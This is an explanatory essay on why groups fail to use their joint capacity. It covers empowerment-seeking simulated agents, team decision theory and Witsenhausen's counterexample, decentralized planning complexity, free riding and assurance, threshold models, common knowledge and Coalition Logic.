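Whether other people's actions count as noise affects the calculated capacity even before anyone changes their behavior. On the raft, a person's capacity is 0.0072 bits if the other 99 hold still, but 0.0036 bits if the others' pushes count as noise. The sum for 100 people then falls from 0.72 bits to 0.36, which is below their independent capacity of 0.5. Treating other people only as noise leaves out what a receiver could learn from all their actions together.

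Shah and colleagues used the interference model to study agents that each try to increase their own empowerment. They first simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could twist only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured its influence over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had.

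In another version, the right-hand agent tried to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent could then get upright with much less strength, even in some cases where it failed when each agent acted for itself. What it could do with the same motor therefore depended on its neighbour's aims, as the bystander's influence did in Yang and colleagues' grid world.

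The second simulation had a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each drawn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Under this rule alone, the flock soon moved in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell steadily. When each agent also steered to keep its own empowerment high, the average stayed much higher, and the flock never aligned but split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

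Capdepuy and colleagues had predicted that agents seeking empowerment would either coordinate or move to where they no longer interfered with one another. The flock did something in between, with local order but no common course. The outcome also depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with earlier simulations whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those flocks stayed together and aligned.

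The flock that agreed on a direction scored lower on a measure of individual control. The raft example suggests that this score could be misleading, because aligned senders have the greatest joint capacity. But Shah and colleagues did not calculate joint capacity for the flock, and agents that only copy their neighbours may have no way of choosing where to go. Shah and colleagues hypothesise the opposite, that groups whose members keep high individual empowerment are easier to steer towards a goal, but they have not tested this.

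In one test, all the other agents in a flock of 100 steered to increase a chosen leader's empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

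## The view that dispersed information limits even people who agree

Joint capacity treats a group as a single person who knows everything its members know. In practice, members know different things, and team decision theory studies how much worse the group does as a result. The theory assumes that all members want the same outcome, so selfishness cannot explain any loss it finds.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory from the 1950s onwards. Malikopoulos (2021) summarises their model in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*. Each member of a team makes private observations and chooses among actions. All members share one payoff, which depends on everyone's actions and on the state of the world. Each follows a decision rule that gives an action for every observation they might make. The information structure specifies who knows what,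 and when.

An information structure is worth as much as the best rules can achieve with it. For two members, this is

V = max over rules a, b of E[u(a(y), b(z), x)]

where x is the state of the world, A observes y, B observes z, and u is their shared payoff. E stands for the average over everything uncertain. The value of a message is V with the message minus V without it.

### What a message is worth

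Suppose the two keyholders must open the strongbox on the right day, which is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. Only A knows which day is right, and each can make only one trip. Without a message, B has to guess, so they succeed half the time at best. If A can send B one bit, they always succeed. Their joint capacity is the same in both cases, because a single mind directing both keyholders could send them on either day.

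The message is therefore worth half the value of the contents. If the contents are worth £100 and the message costs £10, the pair makes £90 on average with the message and £50 without it. If the message costs more than £50, the pair does better by guessing.

The number of bits in a message doesn't determine its value. If Monday is right nine times in ten, B can always go on Monday and the pair will succeed 90 per cent of the time without a message. The day still has 0.47 bits of entropy, nearly half as much as before, but the message is worth only £10, a fifth as much. With four equally likely days, the pair succeeds 25 per cent of the time with no message, 50 per cent with one bit and 100 per cent with two, so the second bit is worth twice as much as the first.

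Messages can also be worthless until everyone has one. Suppose the box needs ten keys and only A knows the day. If the other nine have agreed to go on Monday unless they hear otherwise, the group succeeds half the time without any messages. Telling only eight of them doesn't improve the odds, because the ninth will still go on Monday. All nine messages together are worth £50, so A should send them only if each costs less than about £5.56. With a hundred keyholders, each must cost less than about 51p.

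Even a team with no private information can settle on a poor plan. Suppose everyone knows that the contents are worth £100 on Monday and £10 on Tuesday, but both keyholders habitually go on Tuesday. Neither can improve the result by changing only their own habit. Theorists call such a plan person-by-person optimal. Malikopoulos notes that a team's best plan is always person-by-person optimal, but not every such plan is the best. A group that adjusts one member's rule at a time can therefore fail to reach the best plan.

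### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In these examples, nobody's action changes what anyone else sees. Theorists call such a team static. In a dynamic team, one member's action affects another's information, so an action can also serve as a message.

A static team has a simple solution if all the uncertainty is bell-shaped, observations are linear and penalties grow with the square of the error. Each member's best action is then a multiple of what they observe, plus a constant. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen found a dynamic team of two for which such linear rules are not the best.

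The team's task is to bring a position on a line to zero. The starting position X₀ comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Then:

1. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and moves the position by U₁. This costs k² times the square of the move.
2. The position is now X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees it only through noise with a standard deviation of 1.
3. The second controller subtracts U₂ at no cost. The team then pays the square of the remaining distance from zero.

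The total to minimise is

Cost = k² E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for moving, while the second can move without penalty but has only an imprecise measurement of the position. If the first could send the second the exact position, the second would cancel it and the total penalty would be zero.

In the standard test case, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. The first controller can follow several rules:

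| First controller's rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Move the position all the way to zero | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Move to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.404 |
| Move to one of seven levels | 0.167 |

Suppose the position starts at 3.2. Under the two-level rule, the first controller moves it to 5, for a penalty of 0.13. The second controller reads 4.1 because of a measurement error of 0.9. But the position can only be +5 or −5, so the second controller subtracts 5 and the position ends at zero. Under the best linear rule, the first controller leaves the position at about 3.07. With the same error, the second controller reads about 2.17 and misses by about 1, for a penalty of 0.98.

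The two-level rule works even though the first controller moves the position away from the target, because the move lets the second controller work out where the position is. A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the whole range of positions, so every reading still fits many of them. The two-level rule leaves a gap between the levels that is much wider than the noise. Nearly all of the rule's cost of 0.404 comes from the first controller's moves, so the coordination cost here is extra movement, and the controllers send no messages.

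Using seven levels lowers the cost because the nearest level is usually closer. Lee, Lau and Ho found in 2001 that levels at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, with slightly sloping steps, had a cost of 0.1673. More levels would reduce movement further but would be harder to tell apart. At a spacing of 6.5, about one reading in a thousand falls nearer to the wrong level.

That figure has barely changed since. The lowest cost listed in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) is 0.1669, estimated from 600,000 random draws. The improvement of 0.0004 is smaller than the error in the paper's estimate of the best linear rule's cost, which was 0.9587 instead of 0.96. A new search in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) got no lower than 0.1736.

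Lu and Li's main result is a proof of exactly when linear rules are best. If σ is at most ½, they are best for every k. Otherwise, they are best only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the test case's k of 0.2. At σ = 1 it is about 1.57, so some nonlinear rule must be better at k = 1, a case that Telsang and colleagues had treated as linear. The gain there may be tiny. Lu and Li ran numerical tests at 106 points below the threshold and found an improvement over linear rules at only 39.

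Below the threshold, the best rule for the first controller is also extremely complicated. Lu and Li proved that the ratio of the new position to the old one never settles toward a fixed value, however far out the starting position is. So no rule with a finite number of steps can be exactly optimal, although one may come very close.

Other work suggests that the problem has wider significance. According to Lu and Li, Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that step rules can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, proved the same for versions with bounded noise or an adversary. They also argue that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate communication channel. A channel with limited capacity can't carry the exact position, so the first controller's moves can still add information.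 *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) covers a version with a long series of positions, where the two-level rule still beats the best linear rule for some values of the spread and noise.

Longer chains of people add another difficulty. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, studied a series of controllers in which the first sees the starting position exactly, while each later one sees only a noisy version of the current position and nothing that earlier controllers saw. They restricted all but the last controller to linear rules. With three controllers, they found a case with three plans that no small adjustment could improve. As the spread of starting positions changed, the best plan switched abruptly from one to another at two points. A team that refined its plan only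 through small adjustments could therefore be left with an inferior one.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

A team can do worse than it might because its members lack information, or because nobody can work out the best rules for using the information they have. Computer scientists have studied the second problem by asking how quickly the computation needed to find those rules grows with the size of the task. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

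Tsitsiklis and Athans studied the complexity of decentralized decisions in 1985. Even very simple versions of these problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving them would also give a fast method for every puzzle whose answers are easy to check, such as fitting a school timetable. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis with proving NP-hardness for just two decision-makers, one with two possible actions and the other with three.

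Planning over several steps is harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; dating from 2000) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more members with private observations. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. Provably, no fast method exists for NEXP-complete problems, although one does exist for a single planner who sees everything.

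The difficulty comes partly from the length of the plan. After ten observations with two possible results each, a member may have seen any of 1,024 sequences. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for choosing between two actions after each sequence, a number with 309 digits. The team also has to find rules that work together, since each member acts without knowing what the others have seen.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor with several types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. Two people each see one randomly chosen square and, without talking, name a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree in advance on a complete and valid floor. The number 1,000 takes only ten binary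 digits to write, but a floor a thousand squares wide has a million squares, so their plan is far longer than the description of the puzzle.

These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that ordinary groups do badly. No fast method can solve some team problems, while others are easy. Even a nearly optimal plan is hard to find in the worst case, according to a 2003 result that Goldman and Zilberstein cite. But a simple rule may be good enough in a particular case. In the Witsenhausen test case, the two-level rule achieves about 70 per cent of the seven-level rule's improvement over the best linear rule. A team can also do badly on a problem that is trivial to plan for. The keyholders who have to guess the day fail half the time, and no better plan exists.

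Goldman and Zilberstein identified easier kinds of problem. Their main example is a pair of robots trying to meet on a grid as soon as possible. The robots cannot see each other, and a move sometimes fails. These are their results:

| Team problem | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| General case | NEXP-complete |
| General case, with goals to reach | NEXP-complete |
| Members do not affect each other's situation or observations, and together they see everything | NP-complete |
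| The same, with one goal and equal costs for all actions | A fast method exists |

In the third case, each robot needs to know only the time and its current location, so it can forget the route it took. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed plan for solving one can be checked quickly. In the last case, the robots have a single meeting place and each takes the best route there. With several meeting places, a fast method still exists if no robot ever benefits from changing its destination on the way.

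Communication can make planning easier, but only under generous conditions. If messages carry no penalty and let everyone see the whole situation at every step, the team can plan as a single agent, and a fast method exists. If messages carry a penalty, Goldman and Zilberstein found that the worst-case difficulty is the same as without communication in every class of problem they considered. The penalty may be so large that the best plan never uses a message, which leaves the original problem. When the penalty is small enough for messages to be worthwhile, the team has to plan when to send them as well as how to act.

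They did find that planners don't need to design a special language if the members' observations together reveal the whole situation and every message costs the same. In that case, no language does better than one in which members simply report what they see. This no longer holds if longer messages cost more, because a summary may then be nearly as useful and cost much less.

### Coordination capacity

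People can often coordinate without reporting everything. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, studied the minimum communication people need to coordinate their actions. In their simplest case, chance assigns A an action, A sends B a message, and B then acts. To produce the pattern of actions they want, A must send bits at a rate at least equal to the mutual information between the two actions in that pattern.

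Suppose there are k tasks. Chance gives one to A, and B has to choose a different one, with all the remaining tasks equally likely. Before B knows anything about A's task, B's own could be any of the k, so its entropy is log₂ k. Once A's task is known, k − 1 possibilities remain. The communication needed is the difference:

log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1))

This is far less than it would take to tell B which task A has:

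| Number of tasks | Bits needed to avoid A's task | Bits needed to name A's task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 6.64 |

If there are only two tasks, B must know which one A has chosen to be sure of avoiding it. With a hundred tasks, B would pick the same one as A only one time in a hundred by choosing at random, so very little information is enough to prevent nearly all clashes.

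The figures are averages over long series of assignments, and A must see the whole series before sending anything. A pair who divide tasks only once cannot send 0.0145 bits, but one bit is enough for any number of tasks. A tells B whether A has task 1, and B takes task 2 if so and task 1 if not. With a hundred tasks, one bit is about 69 times the long-run minimum.

The amount of communication needed also depends on who talks to whom. Suppose three people must each take a different one of three tasks, and the first person's task is assigned at random. If the first person tells the second, who then tells the third, the two messages require about 1.58 and 0.58 bits, or 2.17 in total. If the first person sends a separate message to each of the others, Cuff and colleagues found that 0.89 bits per message is enough, or 1.78 in total.

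### Conventions and hierarchy

One reply to the whole view is that groups rarely need to exchange much information, because they coordinate mostly through conventions and hierarchies. Cuff and colleagues partly support this by showing that people who have agreed on a plan and can see the same clock can produce any pattern of joint action without sending a message, as long as no one's action is fixed by chance. In a similar example from Goldman and Zilberstein, two robots agree to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it is not.

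If the nine keyholders who do not know the day each guess separately, the group of ten has a 1 in 512 chance of success. Agreeing beforehand to go on Monday raises this to 1 in 2, and no agreement can raise it further because only A knows the right day. Conventions can replace the messages people use to match one another's actions, but not messages about private facts. Cuff and colleagues find the same limit when chance fixes one person's action, since the others cannot make theirs depend on it without communication.

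A convention can still make private facts easier to convey. The second controller can read the two-level rule only because both controllers have agreed on the levels. In another of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, one robot can see whether the other is at a certain spot, and they have agreed on a different meeting place for each case, so the first robot can tell where to go without a message.

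Hierarchy reduces the number of conversations. A hundred people who all talk to one another in pairs need 4,950 conversations. If 99 of them report to a leader who sends each an instruction, 198 messages are enough, and a public announcement could replace the 99 instructions. But the leader still has to learn what the others know. If only one of the ten keyholders knows the day, and it could be any of them, that keyholder must first tell the leader. An order to go on Tuesday also takes as many bits as a report that Tuesday is the right day.

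A team may not need a leader to work out its plan. Malikopoulos considered teams in which, for example, members see one another's observations and decisions only after a delay. He showed that members who derive their plans for themselves reach the same plan as a manager who works out the best strategy for the whole team. The result assumes that every member has an accurate model of the team's situation and can do the calculation.

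People also have to agree on a convention before they can use it, and this can take a lot of effort, as in the example of the floor with a million squares. The effort is easiest to justify when people will use the convention many times. Drivers who keep right, for example, do not have to negotiate with every oncoming car. A public that faces a new question has no such convention and has to agree on one before it can act.

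## The view that incentives and mutual expectations are the limit

Some economists and political scientists attribute most of the gap between what people could do together and what they do to incentives and mutual expectations. Members of a team carry out a good plan once they have one, because they all want the same result. In most publics, someone can agree with a plan and know their part in it but still stay at home, because the effort may outweigh what they would gain or they may doubt that anyone else will turn up.

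### Olson's argument

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a collective good, even if they all want it and agree on how to get it. A collective good is a benefit that a group cannot practically withhold from other members once one member has it.

A member has reason to pay for the good alone if their share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost:

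F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V

Here C is the cost, V is the value to the whole group, and F is the fraction of that value that goes to the member.

Suppose a £1,000 campaign would win property owners a tax refund of £10,000 in total, and a partly funded campaign would win a proportionate part of it, so that each £1 spent brings in £10. The property may belong to five equal owners or to 5,000.

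| | 5 owners | 5,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner's share of the refund | £2,000 | £2 |
| Each owner's share of the cost, if all pay | £200 | 20p |
| Return to an owner on each £1 they contribute | £2 | 0.2p |

In the small group, any owner would gain £1,000 by paying for everything. In the large group, each owner would gain £1.80 if all paid, but an owner who contributes 20p gets back only 0.04p of the £2 that the contribution brings in, whatever the others do. With these figures, paying alone is worthwhile only in groups of fewer than ten.

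Even small groups tend to buy too little. If each extra £1 brings in less than the one before, an owner with a fifth of the property stops paying once another £1 would bring the group less than £5. The group would gain from further spending until another £1 brought in only £1.

Olson's main evidence is taxation. He observed that no major state in modern history had been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order. He also cited a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14. This evidence is weaker because the bank's secretary said that committees should be small when the bank wanted action, so their small size may not be why they acted.

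### What depends on group size

Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to pay for it. In the example, it gets worse as the number of owners grows because they divide a fixed refund. With many collective goods, each person's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows. If a £1,000 filter gives every household clean water worth £2,000, any household would gain by buying it, whether five households share the supply or 5,000.

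Olson conceded in a footnote that this case is logically possible, but he called it trivial in practice because he assumed that the goods large groups want usually cost far more than they are worth to any one member. His claim about group size therefore depends partly on what the goods cost. He added that a large group would still get much too little of the good. For example, if a second filter costs £3,000 and is again worth £2,000 to each household, no household will buy it alone, although it is worth £10 million to all 5,000 together.

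Organising costs are a separate obstacle. They include communication, bargaining and running any formal organisation. Olson argued that their total rises with the number of members, though the cost per person need not. If contacting each of the 5,000 owners costs more than £1.80, the campaign isn't worth running even if every owner is willing to pay, and the group loses nothing by leaving its capacity unused.

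Olson's remedy for free riding is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. A 50p fine for withholding 20p works on each owner, however many there are. Olson called large groups "latent" because he thought they had a dormant joint capacity that such incentives could mobilise. But somebody has to set up the fines, and Chwe (2001) points out in *Rational Ritual* that people usually want to help punish others only if enough other people do too.

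Fines are sometimes unnecessary when a group has a few large contributors. If one of the 5,000 owners has a fifth of the property, that owner can pay the whole £1,000 and collect £2,000, while the others share £8,000 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Critical-mass theory, which the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver developed, extends the point to a small set of people with enough interest or resources to start an effort. If ten owners each have 2 per cent of the property, each would receive £200. None would pay £1,000 alone, but all ten gain if they pay £100 each, so an agreement among ten people can replace one among 5,000. Any six of them could cover the full amount and still gain, so the others could free ride, but the group is small enough to notice who hasn't paid.

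This makes the large group easier to mobilize, but those who pay also choose what to pay for. If the ten want a refund and the other 4,990 would prefer a new road, the campaign will be for a refund. Centola (2013) notes that a critical mass is also harder to form in large populations where nobody has far more resources than the rest. Yet people of moderate means have started large strikes, protests and revolutions. Success in these cases usually depends much more on how many people join than on how much any one of them gives.

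### Commons that users govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged what became known as Olson's "zero contribution thesis", the claim that no self-interested person would contribute to a public good. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed their own shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found another boat in his spot had good reason to object, so the scheme needed almost no paid monitoring.

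Ostrom drew eight design principles from the lasting cases:

- The resource and its users have clear boundaries.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users organise.
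- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

Several of these principles are selective incentives, or ways of making them easy to apply and acceptable. Olson's logic still holds, but he seems too pessimistic about where the incentives would come from. The commons that Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 users, so a group of 5,000 is not too big to govern itself. The book also covers failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey, so its evidence is not limited to success stories.

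These groups had advantages that a national public often lacks. Their members depended on the resource for a living, met the same problem every season and could see much of what their neighbours did. They had turned a dormant capacity into a usable one over years of trial and error. A public with one chance to respond to something new cannot do the same, unless it can adapt institutions it already has.

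### Free riding and assurance

Some people who hold back would act if they were sure others would. Theorists call this an assurance problem, as distinct from free riding. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume on draining a shared meadow. Two neighbours can manage it, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out. Hume thought a thousand people would find it hard to agree on such a complicated plan, and even harder to carry it out while each looked for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

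A group can fail even when its members want the same thing and mostly trust one another. In the earlier example of the strongbox with ten keys, this can happen even if everyone knows the right day. Say each keyholder will receive £50 if the box opens, and the trip costs £10. Nobody can free ride, because the box stays shut if anyone stays away. Each should go if there is more than a one in five chance that all nine others will. If the others decide independently, each of them must be more than 84 per cent likely to turn up for the chance to be that high. With a hundred keyholders, the figure rises to over 98 per cent.

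Now suppose that any nine of the ten keys will open the box and all ten people still get £50. Someone who is sure the other nine will go does better by staying at home, because they save the £10. Confidence in others, which solves the assurance problem, now gives each person a reason to stay at home.

The two problems also respond differently to pledges. The 5,000 property owners might each promise 20p on condition that at least 4,000 people sign. This removes the risk of paying into a campaign that fails for lack of support, but each owner is still tempted to let 4,000 others sign. Requiring all 5,000 signatures would make every signature necessary, but Olson objected that any one person could then refuse to sign unless bribed.

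Whether a public faces an assurance problem or a free-rider problem therefore affects what would get it to use its capacity. Chwe notes that some researchers think political protest fits assurance better than free riding, because joining becomes safer and more worthwhile as the crowd grows. If they are right, protesters may only need good reason to expect others to join, whereas free riders need a change in what they gain or lose.

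### One person's threshold

People also differ in how much assurance they need. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

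Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is now waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

In general, let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(r) be the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. Then

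r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. For a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, Granovetter found that the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the spread of thresholds grows. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

Chance can have the same effect. If a city's population has Granovetter's original mix of thresholds and crowds of 100 form at random, 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent will stop at one rioter. So about half of the crowds will have at most one rioter. Friendships can also keep a riot from spreading. In simulations where people gave more weight to what their friends did, the original crowd most often produced one rioter instead of 100.

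Individual and joint capacities follow from Granovetter's numbers, although he did not calculate them. Let the outcome be the number of rioters, and suppose one person either joins at once or refuses altogether while the others keep their thresholds. In the first crowd, if the person with threshold 40 refuses, the riot stops at 40 people instead of reaching 100. In the second, any onlooker who joins at once raises the number of rioters from 1 to 100, and the troublemaker can reduce it to 0 by refusing. Each person in both crowds therefore has a capacity of 1 bit, so summed individual capacity is 100 bits in each crowd, although only the first riots. Joint capacity is 6.66 bits in each, since the number of rioters can take 101 values.

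The second crowd's capacity is plainly dormant, since one more person willing to go early would release it. But a chain reaction doesn't give a crowd control over what it does. The crowd in the riot of 100 never decided to have one, and many of the people in it may have wished it had never started. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes a similar model that the economist Thomas Schelling developed at about the same time. Schelling found that such a process can have several resting points, so the same people with the same preferences may settle at a low turnout or a high one.

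### Common knowledge

Granovetter's crowd can see how many people have already joined. People who have to decide without seeing this need to know what others know. Chwe calls a fact common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The extra layers can matter even for two people. With the two-key strongbox, suppose again that only A knows the day, and that A's message to B has an 80 per cent chance of arriving. Each will get £50 if the box opens, but the trip now costs £45, so each needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other will go. A can't be that sure, so A stays at home. B receives the message but realises that A doesn't know this, so B stays at home too, even though both know the right day and want to go. If they had agreed as a team to act on messages, they would both have gone to the box whenever the same one-bit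 message arrived.

A public event solves the problem, because each person who sees it can see that others see it too. Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and televised events owe part of their power to this. In his example, an attempt to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977 led to major riots. Later governments instead gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had changed but could not tell how many others had noticed.

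Without common knowledge, people in a majority can believe they are in the minority. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did. In such an area, opponents of segregation who would act only with majority support might hold back even though they already had it.

One objection is that nobody can think through an endless series of statements about who knows what. *Common Knowledge on Networks (2015)* accepts that ordinary human coordination never reaches ideal common knowledge, and suggests that people rely on shortcuts such as meeting as a group and declaring their willingness face to face. Two people who make eye contact when something happens get most of the benefit of common knowledge without any long reasoning. Members of a large public cannot all make eye contact, so they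 depend more on events that everybody expects everybody else to have seen.

### Citizens and a ruler

People may all obey a ruler only because each supposes that the others will, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in a passage Chwe quotes. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. In his model, a ruler facing two groups of citizens, A and B, can stay in power with the support of either group, but not if both resist.

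Suppose a ruler seizes £30 from group B, and resisting would cost groups A and B £10 each. If B resists alone, it loses £40 in all. If A helps, the ruler must return the £30, but A has spent £10 and gained nothing. A ruler who robs one group at a time can therefore survive, even though the two groups together could remove him at any time.

A has a reason to help B if B will return the favour. If A were the next victim, it would pay £10 to resist and save £30, a gain of £20. Helping B now is worth £10 to A if A has a one-in-two chance of being next, and more if the chance is higher. If the ruler expects the groups to defend each other, he may never seize anything, and neither group will have to pay.

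The groups also have to react to the same acts. Suppose a ruler will fall only if ten groups resist together, and each group independently has an even chance of regarding a given act as a violation. All ten will react to that act only once in 1,024 times. Weingast stresses that citizens' differing positions make it hard for them to settle on common limits without some central arrangement. A constitution or a pact between leaders can set limits that everyone recognises. Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, and Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that constitutional democracy in the United States sustained itself in this way by about 1800, except over slavery.

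Other work supports the emphasis on a shared standard. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023) ask why Europe developed a tradition of arguing for institutional limits on rulers and the Islamic world did not. They attribute the difference to Islamic law, which covered far more of life than Western law and so made abuses easier for citizens to identify. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation from offenders, provided that some institution makes clear what deserves punishment. They admit that they do not yet know how to build such an order where none exists. Their theory better explains how citizens can have power over a ruler without using it than how they could begin to use it.

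A ruler also needs officials to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that widely known human rights laws can help restrain him by shaping what each official expects colleagues to do when told to violate someone's rights. But Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, points out that a ruler can bribe or threaten those meant to enforce the limits. In the example with two groups, suppose A has a three in four chance of being the next victim, so that helping B is worth £15 to A and costs £10. The ruler can bribe A with a little over £5 and still take £30 from B.

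## Whether a public has a power it cannot arrange to use

In Weingast's model, two groups of citizens could remove a ruler who robs one group at a time if they acted together, but they have not agreed to do so. One could say that they have power over him and are failing to use it, or that they will have no power over him until they agree. The gap between what the citizens can do and what they control is wide under the first description but almost absent under the second, because there the power doesn't exist yet.

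### Coalition Logic

The first description has a precise form in Coalition Logic, a formal language for describing what groups can bring about, which Marc Pauly introduced in the early 2000s. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, restates its central definition for a single round in which everyone acts once:

Coalition C can ensure p if there is some combination of actions by C's members after which p holds, whatever everyone else does.

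Neither keyholder of the two-key strongbox can ensure that it opens, because the other may not use their key. Together they can ensure it, because some combination of their actions opens the box.

A larger coalition can therefore ensure everything a smaller one inside it can. The original members can take the same actions as before, which work whatever the newcomers do. If the coalition includes everyone, nobody is left to interfere, so it can ensure any result that some combination of actions would produce. A whole population is then as powerful as a single mind directing all its members, which is also the assumption behind joint capacity.

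The definition usefully separates what people could do from what they happen to know. If a stranger tells the keyholders to turn their keys at noon, the box and the keys stay the same, so it seems odd to say that the stranger has given them a new power over the box. But Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, object that the existence of a working plan is not enough to give a group a power, because several plans may work and members who each follow a different one may fail.

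### Two buttons

Suppose A and B sit in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. A lamp lights if they press the same colour. Both know the rules and want it lit, but they cannot talk and have no earlier agreement. By Coalition Logic's definition they can ensure that the lamp lights, because red–red and green–green both work. Yet neither has a reason to press red without expecting the other to do so. If both choose at random, the lamp lights half the time. With ten colours there are ten winning combinations instead of two, but random choice lights the lamp only one time in ten.

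Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* uses a case of this form to argue that Coalition Logic assumes perfectly reliable communication. To meet Hawke's criterion for joint ability, a pair who cannot communicate must be able to reach the goal if they could talk, and at least one of them must have an action that succeeds as long as the other does nothing that makes failure certain. The criterion assumes that the two share the goal, that neither will knowingly sabotage it, and that both know all this about each other.

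Changing the lamp's wiring changes the answer:

| The lamp lights if | Winning combinations, out of four | Can they ensure it by talking? | Can they ensure it without talking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both press red | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both press the same colour | 2 | Yes | No |
| At least one presses red | 3 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, pressing green is certain to fail, so each person can rely on the other to press red. In the bottom row, either person can light the lamp alone by pressing red. Each person needs to guess what the other will do only in the middle row.

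One consequence is that a pair may be able to achieve a strict goal but not a looser one. A and B can make sure that both press red, but if green–green also counts as success, they can no longer guarantee success because they cannot arrange which colour to press. This cannot happen in Coalition Logic, where anyone who can ensure a strict goal can also ensure any looser goal that it satisfies. The result is strange for a measure of power, but it describes the pair correctly, since the lamp will light every time if someone disconnects the green buttons.

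Separate abilities may not combine either. A can press green to rule out the mismatch in which A presses red and B presses green, and B can press green to rule out the reverse. If both press green, the colours match. But A could instead press red to rule out the second mismatch, and B could press red to rule out the first. To be sure of matching, they would have to agree on who prevents which mismatch, which they cannot do.

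A and B arguably have the ability to light the lamp and merely don't know how to use it. Hawke thinks this makes little difference, because someone who cannot use an ability to guarantee a result cannot guarantee the result. This pair still differs in practice from a pair whose lamp has no bulb, because one word over a loudspeaker would help only the first pair. Hawke's logic can express this difference, since it keeps Coalition Logic's notion of ability alongside the stricter one.

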